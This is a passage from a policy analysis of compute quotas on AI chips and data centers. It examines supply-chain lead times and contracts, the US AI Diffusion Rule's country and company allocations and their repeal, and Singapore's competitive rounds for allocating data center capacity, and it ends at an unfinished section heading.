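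Packaging plants have fewer alternatives to AI chips. TSMC's leading packaging method, CoWoS, is used in nearly every major AI chip and much less elsewhere. But packaging capacity can grow somewhat faster than wafer capacity. It was the tightest constraint on AI chips in 2023, and by May 2026 the research firm SemiAnalysis described it as "tight but easing". TSMC started early work on a packaging plant in Arizona in 2026 and plans to open it by 2029, according to *TSMC Unveils New A13 Process Node and CoWoS Roadmap* (Brown, 2026). Until then, much of the advanced silicon made in Phoenix will need to be packaged elsewhere.

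Substrates get less attention, but an analyst on TSMC's October call named them among the possible limits on AI chips, along with memory, packaging, electricity and networking lasers. Each supplier has to guess how many chips the others' output will allow. A production quota would at least give them all the same number to plan for, as long as it didn't change.

### Orders placed years ahead

Wei has said that he is very nervous about whether AI demand is real, and that careless investment would be a disaster for TSMC. He has reason to be nervous, because after the pandemic customers placed duplicate orders to make sure of getting enough chips, and manufacturers that believed the orders built too much. TSMC now checks demand with both its customers and the cloud companies that buy from them. By October 2026 it was also sending its own teams to check how far along American data centers were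 and whether they had power.

TSMC nevertheless has a 2026 capital budget of $60 billion to $64 billion, compared with $101 billion for the previous three years combined. By May 2026, customers had booked its 2 nm capacity through 2028, and CNAS reports that they had fully booked the fourth Arizona plant before construction began.

These bookings are part of a chain of promises. An AI developer commits to renting computing power for several years. On the strength of that, a cloud company builds or leases a data center and orders chips, and the chip designer reserves wafers, memory and packaging. Public filings and announcements from 2025 give an idea of the amounts:

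- OpenAI agreed in November 2025 to buy $38 billion of computing from Amazon over seven years.
- Nvidia had $50.3 billion of supply commitments in October 2025, when it also owed $26 billion under multi-year agreements to rent cloud computing.
- Micron had settled prices and volumes for its entire 2026 supply of HBM by December 2025.

The sums have since grown with the market. CNAS reports that five large American technology companies planned almost $700 billion of capital spending for 2026, most of it on AI. In June, Epoch AI found that the companies' combined capital spending was on course to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. They would then have to draw on savings or outside money, and lenders care a great deal about how firm the contracts are.

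### Who pays when a quota blocks delivery

Many of these contracts are take-or-pay, meaning the buyer pays for an agreed quantity whether or not it uses it. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, said in its 2025 share prospectus that its committed contracts generally work this way and brought in 96 percent of its 2024 revenue. Such contracts make it easier to borrow money for a data center, because the lender can count on the customer's payments even if the customer's business does poorly.

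Suppose a developer has promised to pay $10 billion a year for five years, and at the end of the second year a regulator halves the computing it may use. The developer still owes $30 billion for the last three years but can use only $15 billion worth of computing. The cloud company loses nothing unless the developer can't pay. If the quota instead prevents the cloud company from installing the chips, the company has nothing to deliver and probably can't charge the developer, but it may still owe the chip designer for the order.

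The loss therefore tends to fall first on the company the quota binds, because it has to pay its suppliers and can't collect from its customers. A contract can change this if it excuses a party when the law makes performance impossible, but a clause that excuses a failure to deliver may not excuse a failure to pay. Most of these contracts are private, so a regulator could not easily predict who would bear the loss.

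Leases can split the risk in other ways. In October 2025 Meta set up a joint venture with funds managed by Blue Owl Capital to own its Hyperion data center campus in Louisiana, and leased the campus back. The first lease term is four years, but Meta guaranteed part of the campus's value for the first 16 years of operation. If a quota made Meta leave after four years, Meta might have to compensate the other owners, up to a cap.

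Nvidia's sales to China provide two examples of a government blocking delivery. In April 2025 the United States began to require a license, with no grace period, for the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for unsold chips and for supplies it had promised to buy. In March 2026, when regulatory uncertainty held up sales of the more powerful H200 to China, Nvidia moved its TSMC capacity to its new Vera Rubin chips, which American companies had already ordered. CNAS mentions no comparable loss in the second case.

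The two cases differ in more than the amount of notice given, but they suggest that a restriction does much less damage if it comes before a company has turned its manufacturing capacity into specialized stock. The H200 case also depended on other buyers, and a worldwide quota would leave few.

### How long chips, servers and plants last

Nvidia releases a new generation of AI chips every one to two years, but owners keep the old ones for longer than that. Alphabet spreads the cost of its servers over six years in its accounts. Amazon shortened the period for some of its servers from six years to five in 2025, partly because AI was making equipment out of date sooner.

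Companies estimate how long equipment will stay useful when they set its accounting life, and a shortage can keep it useful for longer than they estimated. CNAS dates the H100 to 2023, yet the chip cost more to rent in the spring of 2026 than it had several years earlier. Meta said it would keep some older data centers in service for longer because it could not get new servers quickly enough. A limit on chip purchases would similarly make existing chips more valuable, which would partly compensate the companies that already owned them.

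Chip plants last much longer. TSMC depreciates its equipment over about five years, and its 3 nm process, which entered production in late 2022, is nearing the end of that period, according to SemiWiki. Huang told analysts that margins usually become very high after that, because the plant keeps producing but no longer records depreciation on the equipment. TSMC's 7 nm process entered volume production in 2018 and still brought in 10 percent of wafer revenue in the third quarter of 2026. The company is only now winding down Fab 2, which uses six-inch wafers, a size the most advanced plants gave up decades ago.

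TSMC started its fifth Arizona plant in December 2026. If the plant takes as long as the first two, it will reach volume production between mid-2030 and late 2031, by which time Nvidia will probably have replaced its current chips at least twice. TSMC would then need about five more years to write off the tools, so the plant would need customers until about 2036. By comparison, a server bought in 2026 needs a reliable quota until 2031 or 2032.

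### Why production quotas need longer notice

Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling about every nine months. In 2023 it grew roughly sixfold. There is some evidence of a further slowdown, but it is not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's Rubin chips reach customers in quantity.

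If the total amount of AI computing power ever sold grows steadily by a factor of 2.5 a year, the last twelve months of sales account for 60 percent of it. A limit on new chips would therefore slow the total's growth quickly. If a regulator froze yearly sales at the level of the past twelve months, the total would grow 2.8-fold over three years, compared with almost sixteenfold on the current trend. Gains in algorithmic efficiency would further increase what that computing power could do.

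The regulator could freeze either what customers may buy or what plants may make. Even with identical totals, the two quotas would interrupt different investments. A cloud company that loses part of its purchase allowance can cancel a later phase of a data center or, if the limit covers only some buyers, sell its place in the queue. Its chip supplier can offer the chips to someone else, as Nvidia did with its H200 capacity. Under a cap on world production, TSMC could not turn to other AI customers. It could make more phone chips, but phones brought in 21 percent of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026, compared with 68 percent for high-performance computing, a category that includes AI chips and ordinary server processors.

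A production quota can also hurt plants even if it is never revised. If it limits computing power rather than the number of chips, every improvement in chip design reduces the number of wafers it allows. If a new generation gets twice as much performance from each wafer, plants already producing their full quota would have to halve the number of AI wafers they make. Chip designers bring out new generations every year or two, so a plant could face two such cuts before it reached full production.

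To protect a new plant completely, a regulator would have to announce quota changes far enough ahead for TSMC to build the plant and recover its money. Construction and ramp-up alone come to between three and a half and almost five years for the first two Arizona plants. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, a fixed quota would allow roughly 50 to 200 times as much effective compute at the end of that time as at the start, which would defeat the purpose of the quota.

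The regulator can still avoid most of the waste, because tools account for most of the cost of an advanced plant and arrive after the building is up. Chipmakers order the critical machines at least a year ahead, and the Arizona plants need about one to two years from the arrival of tools to volume production. Two to three years' notice of a production cut would often let TSMC stop before it had paid for most of the equipment. It would be left with an empty building, which it could equip later if the quota rose. TSMC already keeps some of this flexibility. When an analyst asked for the timetable of the extra $100 billion it had just promised to Arizona, Wei answered that it depended on the market.

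A regulator also needs patience when raising a production quota. TSMC and the main memory makers invested less in 2023 and 2024 than in 2022, and CNAS blames this caution for part of the chip shortage of 2026. If companies expected a production quota to fall, they would likewise invest less, and if the regulator later raised it, the extra chips might not appear for three or four years. The delay may not bother someone who mainly wants to slow AI down, but it means a regulator can't use yearly changes in a production quota to fine-tune the supply of compute. Limits on purchases or use are better suited to that, with production quotas changing rarely and on several years' notice.

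### When the state is the investor

In China, by contrast, the government plans to pay for much of the construction itself. *China drafts $295 billion plan to build national AI data center grid* (James, 2026) describes a draft plan for a state network of data centers with 80 percent domestic chips. The network is projected for 2028, but Chinese plants may not be able to make enough chips by then.

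If Beijing cut a quota on its own data centers, it would be stranding its own assets, and it could decide to accept the loss without having to persuade a lender. A private company that fears a cut may stop building, while a government may continue for the sake of self-sufficiency even if the plants will stand half idle. Short notice might therefore discourage investment much less in China than in the United States, and an agreement that relied on uncertainty to limit building would then restrain the two countries unequally.

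China's government would still have to worry that the other parties to an agreement could vote to reduce its allowance at the next review. Because of that risk, officials might hesitate to spend $295 billion, or they might refuse any review until the chips had paid for themselves.

They would also care which unit the quota uses. Europe 2031, drawing on Epoch AI's data, puts China's share of world AI compute at about 11 percent measured by electrical power but only about 5 percent in H100-equivalents, because Chinese chips use more electricity for the same work. Under a quota in gigawatts, but not one in H100-equivalents, China could gain computing power by making its chips more efficient. The parties would then have a new reason to reopen a power-based limit each time China's chip plants improved.

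## The US rule that set chip allocations through 2027

The *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), better known as the AI Diffusion Rule, limited how many advanced AI chips most countries could import through the end of 2027. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that licenses exports of sensitive technology, issued it in January 2025, a week before Joe Biden left office. No government has come closer to setting compute quotas for other countries. BIS can also control chips made abroad with American technology or software, which include most advanced AI chips.

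BIS abandoned the rule four months later, two days before companies had to comply, so the quotas never delayed a data center. The design is still worth studying because the officials who wrote it had to decide how fast a quota should grow, how far ahead to publish it, and what to do when the published figures ran out.

### Three groups of countries

BIS counted compute in total processing performance (TPP), a US measure on which one H100 scores about 15,800. The United States and 18 allies, including Japan, Germany, Taiwan and the United Kingdom, had no ceiling. Buyers there mainly had to certify that they would not pass the chips on to companies from other countries. China, Macau and other places under a US arms embargo still faced a presumption of denial, which means BIS refuses a license unless the applicant shows a good reason to grant it.

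Every other country got an allocation. Gayed (2026), in *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*, counts more than 120 countries in this middle group. Each could install a total of 790 million TPP from 2025 to 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. BIS could raise that limit by up to 100 percent if the country's government gave the United States assurances about protecting the chips. No countries were listed as having done so when the rule came out.

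The allocation limited how many chips a country could have at one time, counting only those that arrived from 2025 onward. A chip that broke or left the country stopped counting, so its owner could replace it. Every country had the same limit, so India, with more than 1.4 billion people, was allowed as many chips as Luxembourg.

Fifty thousand H100s is a small number by current standards. OpenAI's campus in Abilene runs about 100,000 GB200 chips on a little over 200 megawatts, and each chip has at least the computing power of two H100s. A country could therefore have run its whole three-year allocation on about 50 megawatts, a quarter of what that campus uses.

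A single buyer could also import up to 26.9 million TPP a year, about 1,700 H100s, without a license, and these chips did not count against the country's allocation. Thirty buyers at that limit would together have imported more in one year than the allocation allowed in three. BIS could accept that because it was trying to stop companies from assembling very large clusters in the middle group of countries, and 1,700 chips are far too few to train a frontier model.

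Companies in these countries could also rent computing power abroad. According to Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS had held since 2009 that selling computing power over a network is not an export. The Diffusion Rule restricted rentals for training the most advanced models but not for other uses, so a Malaysian bank could still run its AI on chips in Virginia. The quota therefore mattered much more to people who wanted to build data centers in Malaysia than to AI users there.

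### The quarterly schedule for approved companies

A company that wanted a large data center in the middle group could apply to become a "national validated end user". It had to meet strict security standards, cut its dependence on certain Chinese equipment and open its records to BIS. In return it got an allocation of its own in each country where BIS approved it, separate from the country's 790 million TPP. BIS published these allocations by quarter:

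| Quarter | Allocation per company and country (million TPP) | Approximate H100s | Growth on a year earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 Q1 | 633 | 40,000 | |
| 2025 Q2 | 949.5 | 60,000 | |
| 2025 Q3 | 1,266 | 80,000 | |
| 2025 Q4 | 1,582.5 | 100,000 | |
| 2026 Q1 | 1,899 | 120,000 | 3.0 times |
| 2026 Q2 | 2,690.25 | 170,000 | 2.8 times |
| 2026 Q3 | 3,481.5 | 220,000 | 2.75 times |
| 2026 Q4 | 4,272.75 | 270,000 | 2.7 times |
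| 2027 Q1–Q4 | 5,064 | 320,000 | 2.7 times in Q1, 1.2 times in Q4 |

The allocation grew eightfold in the two years to early 2027, or about 2.8-fold a year. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, so an approved company's allowance would have grown slightly faster than the market for two years and then stopped growing. If the trend held, chip sales in the last quarter of 2027 would be about twelve times their level at the start of 2025, while the allowance would be only eight times its starting level.

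BIS forecast how large a cluster the biggest training runs would need and set each company's allowance about 12 months, or one generation, behind that forecast. So the 270,000 H100s allowed in late 2026 were what BIS expected the leaders to need in late 2025. Abilene's 100,000 GB200s in December 2025 were equivalent to somewhat more than 200,000 H100s, which suggests the forecast was reasonable for its first year.

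But a company that is a year behind in chips may be less than a year behind in capability. With the allowance growing 2.8-fold a year, a one-year lag means having a bit more than a third of the leaders' chips. If algorithmic efficiency also triples each year, the leaders' effective compute grows about 8.5-fold a year, so they gain a factor of 2.8 in six months. If efficiency grows sixfold a year, they gain it in a little over four months. An approved company that knew the latest methods would therefore be only about four to six months behind. To keep it a full year behind at the slower rate, BIS would have had to allow it less than an eighth of the leaders' chips.

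New algorithmic methods often don't spread immediately. Even so, the chip allocation schedule also depended on a forecast about algorithms, which BIS did not build into the numbers.

The country allocation stayed fixed at 790 million TPP. If the world's stock of AI computing power rose 2.5-fold a year, a country that filled its allocation at the start would lose about 94 percent of its share of the world total in three years. Yet if efficiency tripled each year, the same chips would provide 27 times as much effective compute by then. At those rates, the limit was becoming stricter if BIS cared about a country's position relative to the United States, but looser if it cared about what someone there could do with the chips. The 12-month lag suggests it cared mostly about relative position.

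### Limits set as shares

A company based in the United States or one of the 18 allies could become a "universal validated end user" and build data centers anywhere outside the embargoed countries under a single approval. BIS set no fixed total for these companies, but each could put no more than 25 percent of its AI computing power outside the United States and the allies, and no more than 7 percent in any one country outside that group. An American company also had to keep at least half of its computing power in the United States.

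Suppose an American cloud company owned 2 million H100-equivalents. It could put 140,000 of them in Malaysia. If its total grew 2.5-fold a year, it could have 875,000 there two years later without any change to the rule. A Malaysian company with its own approval could have reached at most 320,000 by early 2027, and all the buyers in Malaysia without approval would still have shared 50,000.

A limit set as a share of a company's compute keeps up with supply automatically, which removes one of the main reasons to revise it. But it doesn't cap the total, since the cloud company can increase its Malaysian allowance by building more in Texas. It therefore steers where compute goes without slowing its growth. A regulator could do both by fixing a total first and then dividing it into shares, as some fisheries do.

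A percentage limit also makes the capacity allowed at one site depend on construction at others. If the company planned to own 10 million H100-equivalents by a certain date, it could prepare a Malaysian site for 700,000. If electrical transformers then arrived late in Texas and the company had only 8 million, the Malaysian limit would fall to 560,000, and part of the new site would stand empty. Under a fixed limit, the delay in Texas would not have reduced the number of chips allowed in Malaysia.

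### What a builder could plan on

The law behind US export controls requires the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to make rules that are "transparent, predictable, and timely" and also flexible enough to adapt. BIS tried to meet both requirements by publishing allocations for three years and leaving later ones open. In *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), BIS explained that the three-year roadmap would give industry predictability, and that security needs, geopolitics and the AI industry were changing too much to set later allocations. BIS and the Departments of State, Energy and Defense would review those allocations every year. They set no deadline for announcing the 2028 figure, so builders might have learned it as early as 2026 or as late as the last week of 2027.

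Even in the United States, a data center that relies on the grid takes about 42 months from the start of construction to full power, which is longer than the three years of allocations the rule set. A builder who broke ground in January 2025 would have finished in mid-2028, half a year after the published figures ended. Because the end date was fixed, a builder who started in January 2027 would have known the allocation for only one year. BIS could have always given builders about three years of figures by adding another year to the schedule every January.

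Unapproved builders also could not reserve part of their country's allocation while they built. To apply for a license, a company needed a purchase order for the actual chips, although the order could be conditional on getting the license. The license normally lasted one year instead of the usual four. BIS presumed approval until the country had used up its allocation, and after that it would refuse. Since builders buy chips last, a company could have started building when 40,000 H100s were left in its country's allocation and found none left when it was ready to order.

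A company with a national approval avoided this race, but BIS required an arrangement between the two governments and could revoke the company's status if either government ended it.

The unit also made planning harder, because BIS counted chip performance while builders design data centers in megawatts. Newer chips do more work per megawatt, so a building sized to hold a full allocation of 2025 chips would be too big for an allocation of 2027 chips. A careful builder would have had to guess which chips it could buy before deciding how much power to order.

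The rule took effect on January 13, 2025, but companies did not have to comply until May 15, or until January 2026 for some of the security requirements for chips, data and staff. BIS used the delay to collect comments. It still counted exports from January onward toward the ceiling, so on paper nobody could avoid the limit by rushing to import chips before May. Chips already on their way to a port on May 15 could complete the journey if they arrived by June 16. The rule had no exemption for data centers that were partly built and still waiting for their chips.

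One threshold in the rule could change without a new decision. BIS required licenses to export the weights of closed AI models trained with at least $10^{26}$ operations. (Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model.) But it exempted models trained with less compute than it would take to match the best openly published model, so the threshold would rise as open models improved. The AI Safety Institute and the Department of Energy would judge which open model was best.

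BIS indexed the threshold to the spread of open models so that companies wouldn't need licenses for capabilities that anyone could download. But the index ignored algorithmic efficiency, so the threshold could never fall below $10^{26}$, even as better algorithms let developers reach the same capabilities with less compute. By Anthropic's own account, most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took less than $10^{26}$, so the control would have missed them.

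### What companies and other countries objected to

American AI companies and US allies argued that the rule could weaken competitiveness and hold back innovation, according to Mondaq (2025). Chipmakers also had reason to dislike it, because it capped sales in most countries. The Biden White House replied that the overwhelming majority of chip orders were small enough to need no license. Even if that is true, the rule could still restrict much of Nvidia's business, because a few very large orders can account for most of the chips.

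Gayed, who writes for investors and favors deregulation, argues that the rationing also pushed friendly governments to negotiate with suppliers outside the United States. The White House, by contrast, expected that clear conditions for buying American chips would help ensure that "the world's AI runs on American rails". The number of customers who would have left depends on whether a rival had chips to sell them. China was the most likely alternative, but its plants may not be able to make enough chips for the state data centers it plans at home.

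Harithas (2025) writes in *The AI Diffusion Framework* that earlier controls had targeted China and a few other countries, whereas this rule also governed where cloud companies could install their own chips and how they had to secure them. An approved company had to notify BIS 180 days before the first shipment to a new data center. BIS justified these requirements by the risk of theft and resale, which it thought existed even in allied countries, and pointed to reports that Chinese companies had bought chips through foreign subsidiaries. It also accepted that American AI developers might need large clusters abroad, and it used the universal approval to allow them.

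Governments in the middle group objected partly to their rank. The group included Malaysia, India and many European countries, since only ten of the European Union's 27 members were on the list of allies. BIS had chosen the allies for their measures against diversion and for having an AI industry likely to serve shared security interests. It offered middle-group countries a doubled allocation and separate approvals for their companies. A Malaysian official deciding whether to build power plants for data centers would still have needed US approval for nearly everything above 50,000 chips, and would have had no allocation figure beyond 2027.

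BIS itself made the strongest public statement of this objection in May 2025, after the change of government. It said the rule hurt relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status", as quoted by Kharon.

### The withdrawal and the rules that followed

On May 13, 2025, the new Under Secretary of Commerce, Jeffrey Kessler, told BIS not to enforce the rule (Reed Smith, 2025). BIS promised a formal repeal and a replacement (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*, 2025). The same day, it issued three guidance documents, listed in Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025). They covered chips used to train AI models, diversion, and China's own advanced chips, and none set a new schedule of allocations.

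The formal repeal took another 18 months. During that time, the quarterly figures stayed in the regulations and kept rising, but BIS ignored them. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes uncertainty about whether parts of the rule that restated older guidance still applied.

Other policies changed in the meantime. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) ended the presumption of denial for license applications to sell certain chips to China and Macau, and the bureau would now consider those applications case by case. The administration also began a program to promote exports of complete American AI systems. According to Pillsbury, the program generally requires the owner of the AI model in a package to be at least 51 percent American-owned. MeriTalk reported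 that officials announced related financing at a summit in India, which the Biden administration had put in the middle group a little over a year earlier.

The repeal came on November 19, 2026, as part of a rule with a different purpose. The rule removed the country allocations and the company schedule, and added license requirements for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. US-headquartered companies that meet reporting conditions are exempt from those requirements.

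The rule also restricts who may use chips that are already abroad. Exporters need a license if they know a data center will provide more than 12 million TPP, about 760 H100s, to companies based in China or other embargoed countries. Linked data centers count together. Operators that were already providing this much have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license or "face future export restrictions", as quoted by Morrison Foerster. This works more like a limit on use than the old allocations did, and it can apply to a data center years after its owner bought the chips.

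BIS released the rule's text three days before it took effect. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, describes the rule as the first policy response to the scandal around Jensen Huang, who had recently resigned as Nvidia's chief executive. Its timing therefore did not come from a scheduled review. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the rule, so BIS was not its main author.

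A Malaysian company that began planning a data center in late 2024 could at first buy advanced chips without a US license. In January 2025 it learned that Malaysia would have a ceiling of 50,000 H100s. The ceiling disappeared in May, and in November 2026 the company needed a license, with no published allocation to plan around. If it kept to the typical American timetable, it would have been close to switching on its first computers by then.

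### What the schedule was worth

The Biden administration could publish the schedule a week before leaving office because US law exempts export controls from the usual requirements for advance notice, public comment and a delay before taking effect. The same exemption made the schedule easy to drop. The next administration did so by instructing its own staff, without having to write a new rule.

Builders probably lost little in this case, because the change removed a limit. A company that had planned for 40,000 chips could still build that or something bigger. Companies would have lost out if they had paid to qualify for an approval that no longer mattered, or had chosen Spain over Portugal because Spain was on the list of allies, but they had only four months to do either.

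A cut would have cost more, and the same administration had already shown that it could impose one quickly. A month earlier, it had stopped sales of Nvidia's H20 to China with no grace period. An investor who saw both decisions had little reason to trust that the US would not loosen or tighten a published allocation.

The week before an inauguration is an unusually bad time to start a three-year schedule, but better timing would only partly protect builders from a change in policy. A builder who starts at a random point in a 48-month presidential term and needs 30 months to reach full power has a 63 percent chance of an inauguration during the project. At 42 months, the chance is 88 percent. A chip plant that takes four or five years to reach volume production is certain to span at least one inauguration. The risk of a real policy change is lower than these figures, because some presidents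 win a second term and some keep their predecessors' policies.

The next government would be less likely to change the figures if it had something to lose by doing so. Publishing them further ahead would not reduce the risk. Congress could put the allocations in a statute, which a president can't repeal alone. BIS could issue long licenses for particular sites, giving each owner a specific promise to defend in court or in public. The agreements BIS offered to other governments might also have helped if any country had signed one in time.

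These protections would work mainly against cuts. When a government raises or abolishes a quota, the companies it restricted have no reason to complain. People who wanted the limit for safety or security lose, and they have no contract to enforce. They would need a law or a treaty to protect them, while a builder worried about cuts might be satisfied with a license that lasts as long as its chips.

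## Singapore's rounds for allocating data center capacity

Singapore has rationed new data center capacity since 2019. Its scheme has lasted long enough for companies to win allocations and build data centers with them, which nobody did under the AI Diffusion Rule. The government awards capacity in occasional competitive rounds, each with its own terms, and sites that already have an allocation keep it. The government rations megawatts to save land, power and water, not specifically to restrain AI, but the limit applies to the same buildings a compute quota would affect.

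### Three years without new sites

Data centers used around 7 percent of Singapore's electricity in 2020, according to ITPro's *Why Singapore stopped building data centres*. The Ministry of Trade and Industry's *Written reply to PQ on new data centres* (2021) told parliament that the government had approved 14 data centers on industrial state land over five years, with an IT capacity (the power available to the computers themselves) of 768 megawatts (MW), up from 12 with 307 MW in the previous five years. In 2019 the government told the industry that it would temporarily stop releasing state land for data centers and stop allowing new ones on state land already in use.

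Companies that already had authorization could still build, as Data Center Dynamics' *Singapore selects Equinix, Microsoft, AirTrunk and GDS for 80MW data center trial* notes. This exemption did much the same job as a notice period, and it protected slow projects as well as fast ones. But it also meant that the total kept growing. Singapore had about 1,000 MW in 2021, according to MTI's *Written reply to PQ on data centres* (2022). By October 2026 it had more than 1,600 MW, including 200 MW that the government had only just awarded. The one earlier round added at most 80 MW, so roughly 300 MW seems to have come from projects approved before the pause or outside the rounds. (The two totals may not count capacity in quite the same way.)

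The ministry had finished its review by January 2022 and said it would be more selective. Puthucheary (2022), in *Speech by SMS Janil Puthucheary at the MCI Committee of Supply Debate*, promised a call for applications by the second quarter of that year, but it did not open until July 20.

### Two rounds, three years apart

The Economic Development Board (EDB), which attracts investment, runs the rounds with the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which regulates digital infrastructure. They judge each proposal on its sustainability, its contribution to Singapore's position as a technology hub, and its wider economic benefits, such as research and training. IMDA's *Summary of Pilot DC-CFA Key Parameters & Criteria* (2022) sets out the terms of the first round, and EDB's *Launch of Second Data Centre* (2025) sets out those of the second.

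| | Pilot round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Call opened | July 20, 2022 | December 1, 2025 |
| Applications closed | November 21, 2022 | March 31, 2026 |
| Provisional awards | July 14, 2023 | August 21, 2026 |
| Proposals | More than 20 | More than 20 |
| Capacity awarded | About 80 MW | 200 MW |
| Winners | AirTrunk with ByteDance, Equinix, GDS, Microsoft | Digital Realty, Equinix, Keppel Data Centres, ST Telemedia Global Data Centres |
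| Power usage effectiveness | 1.3 or better | 1.25 or better |
| Green energy | Applicants propose their own plans | At least 50 percent from approved sources |

Mingtiandi's *Singapore launches application process for 200MW of new data centres* reported that analysts had expected the pilot to award no more than 60 MW. EDB's *Four Data Centre Proposals Selected as Part of Pilot Data Centre* (2023), which announced the awards, set a goal of allocating more capacity within 12 to 18 months. In May 2024, the government announced as part of its Green Data Centre Roadmap that it would provide at least 300 MW more "in the near term" (MTI's *Written reply to PQ on Electricity consumption when data centres' capacities rise* (2025)). But the next awards came 37 months after the first, about a year and a half later than EDB had aimed for.

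The 300 MW is a minimum. The Ministry of Digital Development and Information (MDDI, 2026) told parliament in March that Singapore has no predetermined upper limit on data center capacity. The government can easily raise a minimum without breaking a promise, but this one has no date, so a builder can't plan around it. When a member of parliament asked in September 2026 whether the ministry would reconsider the figure, MDDI gave no new number and said more capacity could come from new sites or upgrades to existing ones.

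Builders know similarly little about the next round. EDB's *Four Data Centre Proposals Selected as Part of Second Data Centre* (2026) says the agencies will review the need for another call in 18 to 24 months, which means between February and August 2028, and they could decide against one. The land set aside for data centers may be a better guide. In October 2025 the government set aside 20 hectares of Jurong Island for a data center park of up to 700 MW. The second round's winners will build on the island, and if all 200 MW go into the park, it will still have room for up to 500 MW.

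EDB also takes proposals outside the rounds from companies that offer unusually large benefits to Singapore, through its Strategic Digital Infrastructure Scheme. This lets the government accept an exceptional project without waiting years for the next round, but it makes total future capacity harder to predict from the rounds alone.

### New terms for new sites

Power usage effectiveness is the total energy a data center uses divided by the energy its computers use, so a perfect score is 1. A site with 50 MW of computers draws 65 MW at a score of 1.3 and 62.5 MW at 1.25, so the second round's limit saves about 4 percent. The green energy rule is a much bigger change because at least half of a new site's power must come from sources such as biomethane, low-carbon hydrogen or solar panels built into its walls.

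Equinix won in both rounds. Its 2023 site had to meet the first round's terms, and its 2026 site has to meet the stricter terms of the second. The government didn't need to reopen the earlier award to impose them. Each decision covers only unbuilt capacity, so the agencies can change the terms every few years without putting an existing data center out of use.

A winner also has its allocation before it starts building. Under the US rule, a builder could find that its country's allocation had run out by the time it ordered chips. Companies that miss out in Singapore find out earlier and lose less money. At least 16 proposals failed in each round, but the companies behind them had spent money mainly on design and paperwork. The delay hurt them more, since a company that lost in July 2023 waited more than 28 months for another call for proposals.

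Some new rules also apply to existing sites. In October 2026 parliament passed the Digital Infrastructure Bill, which requires a license for any data center with at least 3 MW of computing equipment and lets IMDA set efficiency standards for both old and new sites. The standards are still undecided. Lee (2026) reports in *Data centre operators seek adequate time to meet green targets* that Digital Realty asked for a transition period. Two of its three Singapore sites score close to 1.3, but the third, which opened in 2011, scores worse. The government has promised operators enough time, according to MDDI's *New Digital Infrastructure Bill To Strengthen The Foundations For Singapore's Digital Economy* (2026). An old site may need expensive work to comply, but its owner keeps the site's power capacity.

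### From call to operation

Equinix's first award shows how long the process takes. The call opened in July 2022, and Equinix provisionally won 20 MW just under a year later. In November 2024, it expected to open its SG6 data center in the first quarter of 2027 (The Straits Times, *Equinix to Build 6th Data Centre in Singapore With 348M Investment*, 2024). By August 2026, it was aiming for the end of 2027 (Koh, *Singapore approves 200MW data centre expansion with green energy*, 2026).

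If Equinix meets that date, it will have taken about 41 months from award to opening and 53 months from the start of the call. Choosing the winners took nearly a year, a substantial addition to the 30 to 42 months that a typical American build takes. The data center may open with less than 20 MW, which is the capacity of the finished building.

The agencies chose the second round's winners faster, in under nine months. But if the new winners also need 41 months, their data centers will open around January 2030. The agencies will probably decide whether to hold a third round, and perhaps on what terms, before any of them open. They had the same problem in December 2025, when they tightened the efficiency limit while SG6 was still at least a year from opening. A regulator using this method can learn from one round's bids before designing the next, but not much from its results.

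An allocation of megawatts also does not guarantee chips. The new US license requirements began to apply to Singapore three months after the August awards, so a change abroad can reduce the value of a site even if Singapore's own rules fully protect it.

### Capacity that nobody uses

Neither IMDA's pilot criteria nor EDB's announcements give a deadline for winners to start or finish building, or a procedure for taking back unused capacity. Individual awards may well contain deadlines. Nicholas Hanna, a lawyer quoted in Pinsent Masons' *Singapore approves 200MW data centre capacity expansion for four operators*, lists "infrastructure development timelines" among the obligations that investors in these projects and their buyers must now account for. The agencies first make awards provisionally, which gives them time to check a proposal. They later finalized all four pilot awards (IMDA's *Call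 for Application*).

The new law gives regulators a stronger tool by letting them turn the promises a company made to win capacity, such as investment, jobs, research and green energy, into conditions of its license. Lee (2026), in *Major data centres, cloud providers could be fined up to $1m*, quotes the responsible minister, Tan Kiat How: "Scarce capacity should not simply be allocated". A company can hardly deliver the investment it promised without building, so a promise with a date would work as a construction deadline. The law's fines of up to S$1 million or 10 percent of a company's turnover in Singapore, whichever is higher, apply to failures in security, continuity and incident reporting. Lee mentions no penalty for breaking an economic promise.

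A winner might hold an allocation without building, either to keep a competitor out or to wait for equipment to get cheaper. If one of the four second-round winners did so, a quarter of the round's capacity would go unused, and the agencies might not offer replacement capacity until 2028 or later.

Idle allocations would cause a different problem under a compute quota meant to slow AI. They would do no harm while idle, but their holders could all build at once, years after the regulator had decided that the total was too high. A deadline limits that risk, but it has to allow for slow projects. If IMDA had required operation within three years of the provisional award, Equinix would have missed the date by about five months. A better test might be whether the company has ordered its transformers and started construction on time, since it controls those steps but not how long the transformers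 take to arrive.

### Demand that moved to Johor

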